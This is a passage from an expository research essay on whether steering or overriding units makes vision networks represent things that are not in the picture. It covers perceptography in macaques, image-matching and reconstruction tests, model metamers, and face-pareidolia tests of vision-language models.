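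We would expect that last result if the imposed state misrepresented the picture, since the model treats the concept as part of the picture. The lack of injection reports adds little evidence, because a model that identifies only 3% of injections would rarely report one anyway. The visual reports are better evidence. When the researchers intervened on how the model reports, it correctly identified injected concepts under one prompt but still described them as part of the picture under another. So at least some of these descriptions don't come merely from a failure to report the injection.

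Training could make such reports more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a study in which light retraining taught text models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and to name 71.2% of concepts they had not been trained on, without false reports. A vision-language model trained this way might learn to tell injected objects from real ones. It might also learn only to recognise the traces that steering leaves in its activations, and its reports would then be weak evidence of how an untrained model treats the same state.

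### The encoder without its language model

All these answers come from an encoder, a projector and a language model together. When CLIP classifies a picture, it instead compares one summary token from the end of the encoder with the text of each label. LLaVA uses the patch tokens from an earlier layer. Steering a feature in the patch tokens could therefore change LLaVA's description without changing CLIP's choice of label, or the reverse. An experimenter could check this by making the same change in the encoder and recording both the label and the description.

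For a plain classifier such as AlexNet, the experimenter would first have to train a projector to connect one of the classifier's layers to a language model. Training would reward the projector for extracting whatever helps describe the picture, including information the classifier never uses. The projector and language model would then act as a powerful probe. If the combined system reported a face on the ball after the experimenter activated AlexNet's face units, that would show that a system trained to extract such information can decode a face from their activity. AlexNet's later layers might still use the same activity only as evidence for the label "wig".

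## Finding an image that matches the intervention

To measure how a coloured surround changes the look of a patch, psychologists show a person a second patch on a neutral background and ask them to adjust its colour until the two patches look the same. The person responds by choosing a colour, so the method may also work for observers that can't describe what they see. An experimenter who stimulates part of a brain, or overrides units in a classifier, can similarly look for an ordinary image that has the same effect as the intervention.

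### Images that monkeys mistake for stimulation

Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, did this with two macaques. They used a virus to make neurons light-sensitive in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to complex shapes and objects, and implanted an array of small lights over it. Each light activated about a cubic millimetre of tissue. In every trial, the monkey looked at a computer-generated picture, the seed, for 400 milliseconds. The picture changed to an altered version for 150 milliseconds and then changed back. In a random half of the trials, one of the lights came on during those 150 milliseconds. The monkey reported whether it had received stimulation by looking at one of two targets, and earned a drink if it was right.

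The picture changed in every trial, so the change gave no clue to the right answer. On the first day with changing pictures, the monkeys often mistook the change for stimulation. Their false alarms (reports of stimulation in trials without any) rose from 8% and 5.2% to 39.2% and 37.6%. Within a day they learned to ignore most of the changes, and false alarms fell to 8.3% and 6.2%.

The team then searched for alterations that would still fool the monkeys. An image generator made 400 to 1,000 random alterations of each seed, and the monkeys saw each one at least five times. An optimiser then picked the images that increased false alarms without increasing misses, which are failures to report real stimulation. An image that only made the task harder would have increased both. The optimiser identified the features these images shared, and the generator used those features to make two to six new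 variants of each image. The cycle continued until a family of related images caused false alarms at least 60% of the time over 12 or more presentations. Shahbazi and colleagues call the highest-scoring image in such a family a perceptogram.

A search usually took five cycles, and each perceptogram required 30,000 to 50,000 trials over 14 to 20 working days. The team completed 32 searches, using 15 seeds and seven brain sites. They kept mixing in unoptimised images because too many unrewarded false alarms might have undone the monkeys' training.

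Unoptimised images caused false alarms in 2.8–4.1% of trials for one monkey and 4.1–6.1% for the other, while perceptograms caused them in 70.2% on average. If every presentation had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of eight or more in 12 presentations would be about one in 60 million, so luck can't explain the images that reached that rate. The 70.2% may be slightly too high, though, because the team chose these images for their false alarm rates.

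The best evidence that the images reflect the stimulation comes from repeating the search. For each monkey, the team reran one search from the start with the same seed, site and light level, and it converged on images similar to the earlier perceptogram. Brighter light also produced perceptograms that differed more from their seeds, as expected if the images matched a real effect of the stimulation. However, the repeated searches used the same generator and optimiser, so they would share any bias from either.

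### What the monkeys were matching

A false alarm shows that the monkey gives the same answer to an image and to stimulation, but not why. Shahbazi and colleagues acknowledge that stimulation might cause a non-visual sense that something has changed, which the monkeys could confuse with a change in the picture. Two results make this less likely. If any change were enough to cause a false alarm, larger alterations should have caused more of them, but they did not always do so. And when the team showed an altered version of one seed between two views of a different seed, false alarms fell to 0% and 2%, even though the picture changed much more. This second result also means that the monkeys mainly matched the change from the seed to the altered image, not the altered image by itself, so a perceptogram is not a complete picture of what the monkey saw.

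*Similar neural and perceptual masking effects of low-power optogenetic stimulation* raises the more general objection that rewarding animals for reporting stimulation doesn't directly test whether stimulation can replace something seen. In that study, monkeys earned rewards only for reporting a visual target, so they had reason to ignore the stimulation. Stimulating the part of the primary visual cortex that responds to the target's location still hid the target from them. Perceptography partly answers the objection because its monkeys lost a reward with every false alarm. Perceptograms lowered their success by 60.0 and 64.3 percentage points in trials without stimulation and raised it by only 7.9 and 6.5 points in trials with it. If the monkeys could easily have told perceptograms from stimulation, they probably would have.

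The picture on the screen also changed during every stimulation, so the monkeys learned to report stimulation combined with a random alteration of the picture. Shahbazi and colleagues expect this to matter little, since most alterations were small and went in different directions.

The search is also limited to images the generator can make. Shahbazi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Visualizing the Unseen* that a generator of the type they had used can produce any natural face but not one distorted in ways real faces never are. The 2024 study partly got round this by laying one generated image over another, and the team has since built a more flexible generator. Some of the gap between 70% and 100% may come from this limit, and some from effects that no flat picture can reproduce, such as an impression of depth.

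### What stimulation added to the picture

The patient with electrodes in his face region saw a face on whatever he looked at. The perceptograms from 2024 were less consistent. When the team ran an object detector on them, 82% of its labels also applied to the seed, so most of the original picture survived. The new labels overlapped by only 0% in one monkey and 7% in the other between perceptograms from the same site, no more than between different sites. The effect of stimulating a site therefore depended heavily on what the monkey was looking at. The implant couldn't record from neurons, so the team doesn't know what the stimulated neurons normally responded to.

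In a later study, *Perceptography of face neurons*, Shahbazi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also recorded from the neurons. They stimulated one site in a region of face-selective neurons and another outside it. Stimulating the face region produced perceptograms in which faces emerged, whether the seed was a face or an object. The faces appeared only on the side of the picture opposite the stimulated hemisphere. Stimulation outside the region distorted the whole picture but did not add faces to objects. The study is a conference abstract and gives no counts, so it's hard to judge how consistent the effect was. The result is still close to the patient's report, and the monkeys indicated both the kind of object and its position without words.

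### Matching a patch to an illusion

Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the psychologists' colour-matching experiment on artificial networks. These were not classifiers. Six small networks, with two or four hidden layers, had learned to remove noise, blur or both from photographs, and a seventh, with 17 layers, removed noise. For a patch of colour t on a coloured surround s, the team searched for the colour that would produce the same response on a neutral surround w:

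t′ = the colour t* that minimises ‖r(t*, w) − r(t, s)‖

Here r is the network's response at the position of the patch.

As a simplified example with brightness, suppose a network blurs its input slightly, so that its response at a patch is 0.9 times the patch's brightness plus 0.1 times the surround's. A grey patch of 0.5 on a white surround of 1 gives 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. On a grey surround of 0.5, the patch would need a brightness of (0.55 − 0.05) / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 to give the same response. The white surround shifts the response to the patch towards white, which is called assimilation. To people, a grey patch usually looks darker on a white surround, which is called contrast.

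An experimenter could skip the search, read the response of 0.55 directly, and conclude that the patch looks lighter to the network. The same group's earlier paper, *Convolutional Neural Networks Can Be Deceived by Visual Illusions*, took this approach. But reading the response directly assumes that it represents brightness, which is reasonable only because these networks output pictures. Activations in a classifier have no such direct interpretation. If a face unit's activation rises from 1 to 5, the numbers don't show what kind of face, if any, the change corresponds to. Matching assumes only that two patches look the same to the network if they produce the same response. Matching also gives a colour, which Gomez-Villa and colleagues could compare directly with the colours people choose.

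Shifts in the simpler networks' responses to ten well-known illusions agreed with human perception about 80% of the time. But in the matching experiment, the same networks showed assimilation where people show contrast. In the networks with four hidden layers, the effect was about as large as in people, but in the opposite direction. The 17-layer network showed almost no illusion.

The two methods used different pictures, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. In the coloured illusion most similar to the matching experiment, the simplest networks' responses also shifted in the opposite direction to human perception. The main advantage of matching here was that its result had a size and direction that could be checked against people's choices.

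### A matching test for a classifier

The same idea could test whether overriding a classifier's face units makes it register a face, though no published study seems to have done this with an image classifier. The experimenter would show the network a picture of a ball, override the face units, and record the activity in a later layer. They would then remove the override and search for a picture that produces the same activity in that layer.

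*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a suitable search. It measures the distance between the activity an image produces at a chosen layer and a target pattern, calculates how each pixel affects that distance, and adjusts the pixels in small steps to reduce it. The method was meant for fooling networks, but the target can be any pattern of activity, including one from an altered run.

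If the search finds an exact match, and no connections bypass the chosen layer, everything after that layer is identical in the two runs. If the matching picture shows a ball with a face on it, the network would process the altered ball from that layer on exactly as it processes that picture. That would be much better evidence of a false representation than the network answering "face".

The test could also separate a change in what the network registers from a change in its bias, if the experimenter compares activity in the layer before the scores. Raising the offset for the label "face" doesn't change that layer, so the original picture of the ball remains a perfect match, but it may no longer be one if the experimenter drives the face units. Matching only the final score would not tell the two changes apart.

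In Grant and colleagues' toy network, adding the face direction changed the answer for both balls, but only the second would pass this test. None of the four pictures matches the altered first ball, which activated the hidden pathway.

### A state that no image produces

Sometimes no image at all can match. Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a layer has three units with activations h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = x₁ + x₂. The experimenter raises the first unit by 1 and leaves the others alone, so the target is a change of (1, 0, 0). Changing the pixels by d₁ and d₂ changes the units by (d₁, d₂, d₁ + d₂). The squared mismatch is

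(d₁ − 1)² + d₂² + (d₁ + d₂)²

This is smallest when 2d₁ + d₂ = 1 and d₁ + 2d₂ = 0, which gives d₁ = 2/3 and d₂ = −1/3. The units then change by (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). Each is 1/3 away from its target, so the total distance is √(3/9) ≈ 0.58. No change to the pixels can match the intervention exactly, because the third unit equals the sum of the other two in every image, and the intervention breaks that rule.

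Whether this matters depends on what the next layer computes from the three units. The table shows three possibilities for a single unit in that layer.

| The next unit computes | Effect of the intervention | Image that matches |
|---|---|---|
| h₂ | None | The original image |
| h₁ + h₃ | Rises by 1 | Any image with 2d₁ + d₂ = 1 |
| max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃) | Rises from 0 to 1 | None, because it is 0 for every image |

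With h₂, the intervention has no effect, and with h₁ + h₃, it has an effect that ordinary images also produce. In both cases, the mismatch of 0.58 disappears in the next layer. With max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃), the intervention activates a hidden pathway, and the mismatch persists.

Real networks can have the same problem as the toy layer, which has more units than the image has pixels. AlexNet takes in about 150,000 numbers, and its first layer puts out more than 250,000, so many combinations of activations in that layer can't come from any image. An exact match is easier to find in the later layers, which are much smaller, but is also less likely to be unique.

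### Searches for matching text

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves, under fairly general assumptions, that steering a language model almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. A prompt is a sequence of separate tokens, so the activations that prompts produce are isolated points. Steering shifts one of these points, and the shifted point has practically no chance of landing exactly on another. The proof doesn't carry over directly to images. If pixels can take any brightness, the activations that images produce form continuous surfaces, and a shifted point may land on one of them.

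Their experiments are more relevant to images. They searched for a matching prompt by trying every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeping the one that matched, and moving on to the next position. The search recovered the original prompt from the activations of an ordinary run, but when given steered activations, it found no match even for the first token, in any of three small models. This failure is much more informative because the same search succeeded on ordinary activations.

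Mishra and colleagues then accepted the nearest token at each position instead of an exact match. This usually gave back the original prompt, which didn't produce the steering effect they were trying to match. Similarly, if an experimenter overrides a network's face units while it views a ball, the closest matching image might be the ordinary picture of the ball, even though the override changed the network's answer. The experimenter should therefore check that a matching image also produces the changed answer.

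Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, settled for approximate matches. They took short biographies, changed the information about gender in a model's representation of each one, and used a second model to turn the result back into text. After one such change from male to female, readers judged 86% of the biographies to be about women, compared with 10% of the originals. In one example, a male lawyer became "Ms. Wax". The new text also added family law to her practice areas and changed the date of an award from 2017–2018 to 2016. The addition of family law could be a sign that the change affected more than names and pronouns, but the date presumably has nothing to do with gender. Turning a representation back into text introduces errors of its own, so the experimenter also needs to convert the unaltered representation and see what changes.

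### When several images match

In the toy layer, if the next unit computes h₁ + h₃, the experimenter can match the intervention by raising the first pixel by 1/2 or the second by 1, even though the second pixel has no influence on the unit that the experimenter raised. So an image can match the intervention's later effect without showing what that unit normally responds to.

In a real classifier, a matching image may look the same as the original. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a method by Sabour and colleagues that makes tiny changes to one picture until the network's internal activity resembles its response to a completely different picture, while a person still sees the original. A search that started from the ball could therefore end with an image that still looks like the ball but produces later activity matching the overridden run. Networks can also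 respond in the same way to images that people would never confuse.

Such a match would still show that some image can produce the altered state, but not what the state stands for in terms a person could recognise. To investigate that, the experimenter could start the search from many different pictures and look for what the matches have in common. If nearly all of them contained something like a face, that would be good evidence about the content of the state. If some contained faces and others contained only faint noise, a face would be one of many possible descriptions of the state.

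Using an image generator, as in perceptography, would make the matches easier to interpret because the generator excludes most meaningless patterns of pixels. But a generator trained only on faces would return faces whatever the experimenter did to the network. As a control, the experimenter could override other units by the same amount and check whether the generator returns faces for those too.

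### When no image matches

A search can fail because it gets stuck, because the generator can't make the right image, or because no image produces the altered state. To test the search, the experimenter can run it on activity from new, real photographs. If it matches that activity closely but leaves a large mismatch for the overridden run, the search is probably not the problem. To test the generator, the experimenter can let the search use arbitrary pixels as well as generated images. The matching image doesn't have to look natural, and an object detector rated only three of 20 perceptograms as natural images.

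Even if no image produces the state, the network may still be processing the ball as if it had a face. Grant and colleagues describe values that affect the output only through their sign. Suppose such a value stays between −3 and 3 for real images, and the experimenter raises it to 10. No image produces a 10, but the network gives the same output as it would for 3.

The size of the mismatch at the overridden layer also doesn't reliably show whether the mismatch matters. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen compared interventions that relied on planted pathways with harmless ones that only moved activity in directions the network ignored. They set three standard measures of distance from natural activity to flag 90% of the interventions that relied on the pathways. The same measures flagged between 93% and almost 100% of the harmless ones. Liu and Chen's own test, which holds later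 units within their normal ranges, flagged none of the harmless ones.

An experimenter who finds no matching image could therefore trace the mismatch forward through the network. If it disappears before the output, the unnatural part of the state had no effect on the answer. If it persists, the experimenter can hold the later units within their normal ranges and see whether the network still answers "face." If it doesn't, the answer depended on the mismatch, and the experiment gives little reason to think the network registered a face on the ball.

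## Reconstructing an image from the network's internal state

A matching image shows that an ordinary picture can put a network into the same state as an intervention does. Researchers also use images to examine a network's state, by converting the activations at one layer into an image and looking at what it contains. If an experimenter shows a network a ball while driving its face units, and the resulting image is of a ball with a face on it, the result resembles the patient's report. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers converted the activations into an image.

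### Two routes to a picture

One route is the search that the matching test would use, with one addition. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied it to an early convolutional classifier. Let Φ(x) be the activations that an image x produces at some layer, and Φ₀ the activations they want to turn into a picture. Starting from random noise, they looked for

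x* = the image x that minimises ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures the mismatch with the target. The second term, called a prior, is added to penalise images that don't look like photographs, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too sharply. When λ is 0, any image that reproduces the activations will do. A larger λ gives a picture that is easier to read but may match the activations less well.

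The other method is to train a decoder. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to predict a photograph from the activations it produced in AlexNet. They penalised the squared error of each pixel, so the best prediction was the average of all the natural images that could have produced those activations. Suppose a pixel is 0.2 in half of those images and 0.8 in the other half. Predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 every time. Predicting 0.2 gives an error of 0 half the time and 0.36 the other half, which averages 0.18. The decoder therefore predicts a grey that none of the images contains, and the resulting blur shows what the layer has lost. Even from the 1,000 class scores, the decoder recovered the colours and rough positions of large objects.

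Many newer decoders rely on an image generator, a network that has already learned to turn a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The decoder only has to translate activations into that list. The pictures are sharp even where the activations lack information, so blur no longer shows what is missing.

### Shapes that are not in the picture

Kobayashi and Nishida (2026), in *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks*, used the search to look for illusory contours. In a well-known example, people see a bright square in front of four discs, although the picture contains only four discs, each with a wedge missing. Kobayashi and Nishida took a network's activations for such pictures and searched for an image that would reproduce them. They constrained the pixels of the inducers, the shapes that cause the illusion, and optimised the rest.

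The illusory shape appeared in reconstructions from the early layers of several convolutional networks trained to recognise objects. It did not appear with untrained networks or control images. Reconstructions from networks trained to predict responses in the human early visual cortex showed blurry but discernible surfaces.

The controls matter because the original picture always reproduces its own activations exactly. If the constraint keeps the inducers unchanged, a picture with no illusory shape is a perfect solution, and the search must have settled on another image that matched nearly as well. A prior or an unfinished search could have filled the gap between the inducers, but either would probably have done the same for untrained networks and control images. The most likely explanation is that training makes an early layer respond to the inducers much as it would to a real shape.

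Kobayashi and Nishida conclude that these networks perceive illusory contours in a similar way to humans. *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours* (Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues, 2018) reached the opposite conclusion. The reconstructions are evidence about what early activations resemble, but they don't show that later layers treat those activations as a shape. The study is also a conference abstract without counts, so it's hard to judge how often the shapes appeared.

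### A second face on a cat

Mehrer and colleagues used a generator to picture the effect of stimulating face-selective units. Their network arranges its units on a simulated sheet of cortex, and its deepest layer has 25,088 of them. The generator makes a picture from a code of 512 numbers. To get from one to the other, they fitted a linear map

z = Wh + c

where h is the layer's activations, z is the generator's code, and W and c are fixed numbers. They fitted the map on 30,000 images that the generator had made, so the right code for each was available. Without stimulation, the decoded pictures closely matched the originals.

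Mehrer and colleagues then simulated an electric current at face-selective sites while the network processed images they had not used to fit the map. The current added activity that was strongest at the site and faded with distance. At 1,000 microamperes, a cat's tail turned into a second face. In another picture, a bear's face grew larger. The researchers saw face-like features on the original object "in several cases". Stimulating sites with low face selectivity did not reliably produce these features. They compare these pictures to the faces the patient reported.

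The resemblance is striking but less surprising given that the map is linear. Adding activity d changes the code by Wd, just as it would change a linear score for "face". In Mehrer and colleagues' formula for the current, d depends on the site and strength of the stimulation but not on the picture, so a given stimulation shifts every picture's code by the same amount. The generator determines where and how that shift appears in the image. They also stimulated the same layer that the map reads, so no later part of the network processed the added activity before it became a picture.

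The researchers chose the sites because the units there respond to faces. If the 30,000 images included enough faces, the map would have learned to associate high activity in these units with faces. Adding such activity would then tend to add a face to the reconstruction, however the network itself would have processed it. The result is good evidence that the units carry information about faces in a form that a linear map can read, but much weaker evidence that the network registered a second face on the cat. A stronger test would stimulate an earlier layer and decode a later one, so that the network's own processing came between the two.

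### Checking reconstructions against what people see

Researchers can compare a picture reconstructed from a person's brain activity with what that person reports seeing. In *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity*, Cheng, Horikawa and colleagues (2023) scanned seven people while they looked at natural images. The researchers trained decoders to use the scans to predict the activations that a classifier produced for the same images, and a generator turned the predicted activations into pictures. They then showed the same people visual illusions. In one, two sets of parallel lines meet with a slight offset, and people see an extra line along the join.

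For the figures in which the illusory line was perpendicular to the real ones, Cheng and colleagues found the most prominent orientation in each reconstruction. In 61.1% of 275 trials, it was closer to the illusory line than to the real ones. The screen showed only the real lines, so faithful copies of it would give a proportion close to zero rather than 50%. When the researchers gave the generator the classifier's own activations for the figures, with noise added to match the brain data, the proportion was near zero. The illusory lines therefore came from the brain activity and not from the decoding method.

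The reconstructions also changed as the illusion did. Earlier research found that people see a weaker illusory line when there are fewer real ones, and the proportion fell when Cheng and colleagues used three real lines instead of nine or 19. It was also higher in the part of the picture where people see the illusory line than elsewhere. In a second illusion, colour seems to spread from a few coloured lines into the space around them. A small gap in the figure weakens or removes this effect, and the colour largely disappeared from the reconstructions when the gap was present, although the red areas on the screen were the same. Two other ways of generating the pictures gave similar results.

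These checks are better than any available for the cat. They show that a decoder trained only on ordinary images can reveal content that was not in the picture on the screen. But the classifier's activations may still have had something in common with those for a real line, despite the near-zero result. Cheng and colleagues' generator had learned to turn a picture's activations back into that picture, so it would tend to leave an illusion out.

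### What the generator adds

Some of the same researchers found that a generator can also produce convincing pictures from shuffled brain scans. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested two published methods that combine brain scans with a text-to-image generator. They shuffled the values of each voxel, the smallest unit of a scan, in the scans for the test pictures, so that the data no longer matched any particular picture. One of the original studies had generated five images for each test picture and shown the one most similar to it. Shirakawa and colleagues did the same with the shuffled data and still got convincing results.

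On a dataset whose test pictures did not overlap with the training pictures, both methods did much worse, and they returned realistic images even when people had been looking at simple geometric shapes. Part of the reason lies in the linear decoder, whose output is always a weighted sum of the examples it learned from:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ

Here each y is the code of one training picture, and the m's depend on the brain activity. The pictures in the original dataset fell into about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis. If the training pictures cover only a few kinds, the decoder can only blend those kinds. When Shirakawa and colleagues left one group out of the training data, the decoder often failed to identify that group in a single test. Mehrer and colleagues' map has the same form, but 30,000 varied codes should easily cover 512 dimensions, so this problem probably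 doesn't affect it.

Simpler decoders also add details that are missing from their input. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained one on descriptions of edges in greyscale pictures, which contain no colour, and it often coloured the sky, grass and trees correctly. Another decoder produced somewhat realistic images from random activations. A reconstructed image therefore doesn't show whether its colours came from the activations or were filled in by the decoder to suit the subject.

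Shirakawa and colleagues recommend a recovery check, in which the experimenter gives the generator the true activations for a picture and sees whether it reproduces the picture. The two text-guided methods failed because their images showed the right kind of thing but did not look like the originals. Mehrer and colleagues' decoder did much better on its unstimulated pictures, but this check provides little evidence about activations that no picture would produce.

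An experimenter can also replace the signal with one that carries no information. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, propose measuring how much a reconstruction's score depends on the real signal, using comparisons within each category. This should detect cases where the decoder extracts only the category, such as "face", and the generator supplies the other details. They have not yet validated the measure on independent data.

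A third check is to vary the strength of the prior. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) searches for images that match features predicted from brain recordings, first by adjusting pixels directly, then with an untrained network, and finally with a generator trained on photographs. If a face appears only with the trained generator, the generator may have supplied it. If it appears with all three, it probably comes from the features.

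### Information the network does not use

Even a perfect reconstruction can mislead, because it shows what the activations contain, not what the network does with them. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that discards no information before its final step. It mislabelled 29.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as a standard 18-layer network (30.4%). Running the classifier backwards from its final state recovers the original image exactly, but only 1,000 of the numbers in that state served as class scores, and the rest had no influence on the label.

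Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores from one photograph with the numbers unused in classification from another, then ran the network backwards. For a simple version with two pixels, suppose the score is their sum, s = x₁ + x₂, and the unused number is their difference, n = x₁ − x₂.

| Image | x₁ | x₂ | Score s | Unused n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, bright on the left | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
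| B, bright on the right | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Score from A, unused number from B | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

The combined image is bright on the right, like B, but gets the same score as A. With real photographs, the combined image looked like the second but got exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. A reconstruction from the complete final state would show the second photograph in full detail, even though the label depended only on numbers from the first. Jacobsen and colleagues got a similar but approximate result in an ordinary 152-layer network by searching for images with matching scores.

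Dosovitskiy and Brox found a milder case in AlexNet. Their reconstructions from the class scores depended little on the five highest scores and mostly on the small ones. The network's prediction is the label with the highest score, so most of the information that made the reconstructions recognisable played no part in the prediction.

Reconstruction is like a probe that outputs a picture, and showing that the network uses the information in that picture requires an intervention. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) found that applying a particular rotation to an encoder's features predictably changed the colours of the decoded image. This shows how the features encode colour. To test whether a classifier uses that colour information, an experimenter would pass the rotated features to its later layers and see whether the labels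 change.

### Images that only the network recognises

When several images fit the same activations, a reconstruction shows only one of them. Mahendran and Vedaldi produced five different reconstructions of one photograph from 1,000 numbers near the network's output, and described all five as practically equivalent for the model. Their prior kept the search close to natural-looking images, and without it, other images that fit the same activations can look much stranger.

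Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied such alternatives by starting from noise and adjusting it until it produced nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network. They call the result a model metamer, after the physically different lights that people see as the same colour. They accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations of two random images match each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label.

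People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs, and people usually recognised them. For all ten standard networks tested, recognition fell at later stages and was near chance (about 6%) at the last ones. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, although the network classified them as reliably as the photographs. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

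Other networks usually failed to recognise the late metamers too, which means that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Training a network on images altered to make it misclassify them made its metamers easier for people to recognise, but never as easy as photographs. Adding a prior for smooth images to the search also made the metamers easier to recognise, but by less. Feather and colleagues left such priors out of their main tests because a prior can hide how different a network's metamers are from anything a person would recognise.

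When a reconstruction shows a face, noise may fit the same activations just as well. The face can still be a fair description of how the network treats photographs, since photographs rarely look like noise. But the claim should be that, among natural images, those with faces fit the activations best. An experimenter can test this by comparing how well many natural images with and without faces fit.

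In feature visualisation, a related method with a longer history and more serious problems, researchers search for an image that activates one unit as strongly as possible, instead of one that reproduces a whole layer's activations. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that such images can be unrelated to what the unit does on photographs. They gave a classifier a small extra circuit that could tell photographs from the artificial images produced during the search. A unit in the altered network responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. They could also make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa. When they altered the whole last layer in this way, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

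In another network, they added units that were inactive on natural images and became active only during the search. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualisation, and accuracy did not change. Liu and Chen later used the same principle when they planted pathways to test interventions.

Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary, unaltered networks process visualisations along largely different paths from natural images. They proved that feature visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only if the researcher already knows a great deal about the network, and they suggest building networks with a structure that makes it more reliable. Reconstructing an image from a whole layer is safer when the activations come from a real photograph, because the experimenter can compare the result with the original. This check isn't available when the experimenter has driven some of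 the units.

### When the original picture comes back

A reconstruction, like a matching image, may show only the ordinary ball even when an intervention has changed the network's answer to "face". In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to the activations of several networks and searched for the image whose activations best matched the noisy ones. In the early and middle layers of VGG19, they recovered the original photographs almost perfectly even when the correlation between the altered and original activations had fallen to 0.3. An image therefore corresponds to a large region of possible states.

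Driving face units pushes the activations in a consistent direction, so it may affect a reconstruction more than random noise of the same size would. But if the search returns an ordinary ball, that is only weak evidence that the intervention did nothing, because the many units the experimenter left alone may be enough to restore the ball.

Onoo and colleagues propose defining what a state represents by what a chosen readout recovers from it. A state misrepresents the picture if the readout recovers something that is not in the picture. This definition allows for errors, as Harding's criteria do, but it makes the content depend on the readout. The same state of the driven network may represent a plain ball if the readout is the search for a matching image, and a face if the readout is the network's own label.

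The network's later layers are the more relevant readout of what it registers, because they are the ones that use the activations. An experimenter can take them into account by reconstructing an image from a late layer, after the network has processed the driven activity. As with a matching image, the experimenter can then check that the intact network gives the changed answer when shown the reconstructed image.

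## Testing with images designed to separate the explanations

Testing an intact network with pictures alone puts its units only into states that pictures can produce. Experimental psychologists usually work this way because they can rarely switch off part of a person's brain. They design pictures for which competing explanations of what the observer sees predict different answers.

Ordinary photographs seldom separate competing explanations. As Biscione, Yin and colleagues (2024) point out in *MindSet*, an object's shape and texture usually both indicate what it is, so a network that classifies by texture can give the same answers as people who classify by shape. A picture of a cat with an elephant's skin would separate shape from texture. Biscione and colleagues assembled controlled pictures for 30 findings from psychology.

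### Faces in electrical outlets

People can see a face in an electrical outlet and still know that no one is there. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) used such objects to test whether a model answers "human" because of the face-like arrangement. They started with photographs in which people had marked an apparent face and judged what kind of being it belonged to. For the main test, they chose 400 faces that people had not judged to be human.

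Each face-like region had three controls from the same photograph. The first was a square of background, taken with the same camera and lighting. The second was the region itself, cut into an 8 × 8 grid and shuffled, which kept the colours and local texture. The third was a plain patch of the region's average colour. If the arrangement matters, a model should answer "human" more often for the region than for any control.

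Six models chose between "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" and "other", and the instructions described "human" as "a human face". LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM answered in words. Two versions of CLIP picked the category whose description best matched the picture. A vision transformer without language picked the category whose examples had features most similar to the picture's. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose "human".

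| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled region | Average colour | Real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 93.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 | 70.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 | not tested |
| Vision transformer | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 | not tested |

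Only LLaVA-1.5 and SmolVLM answered "human" more often for the regions than for any of the controls. SmolVLM answered "human" for just 19 of the 400 regions, but for at most one picture in each set of controls. Without the controls, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL would have looked much the same. But Qwen2-VL answered "human" for every plain patch, and even when Chen and colleagues gave it the question with no picture. When they asked it to describe 20 of the plain patches, it described a person each time.

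CLIP favored shuffled regions partly because of the descriptions it had to choose from. It has to pick the best match, and a picture can't match "none of the above" very well. Chen and colleagues then gave each category four descriptions, including "a texture or pattern that is not a face" for "other". The smaller CLIP's rate for shuffled regions fell from 86.0% to 22.0%, and its rate for intact regions rose from 18.8% to 36.2%, higher than its rate for any of the three controls.

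LLaVA-1.5's preference for the regions also depended on the wording. When the question gave only the category names, the model answered "human" for 11.0% of the regions and 16.8% of the backgrounds. When the question also mentioned a possible face-like pattern and included such patterns under "human", the model gave that answer for 96.2% of the regions and 100% of the plain patches. The arrangement therefore influences LLaVA-1.5's answer to one version of the question, but not to every version.

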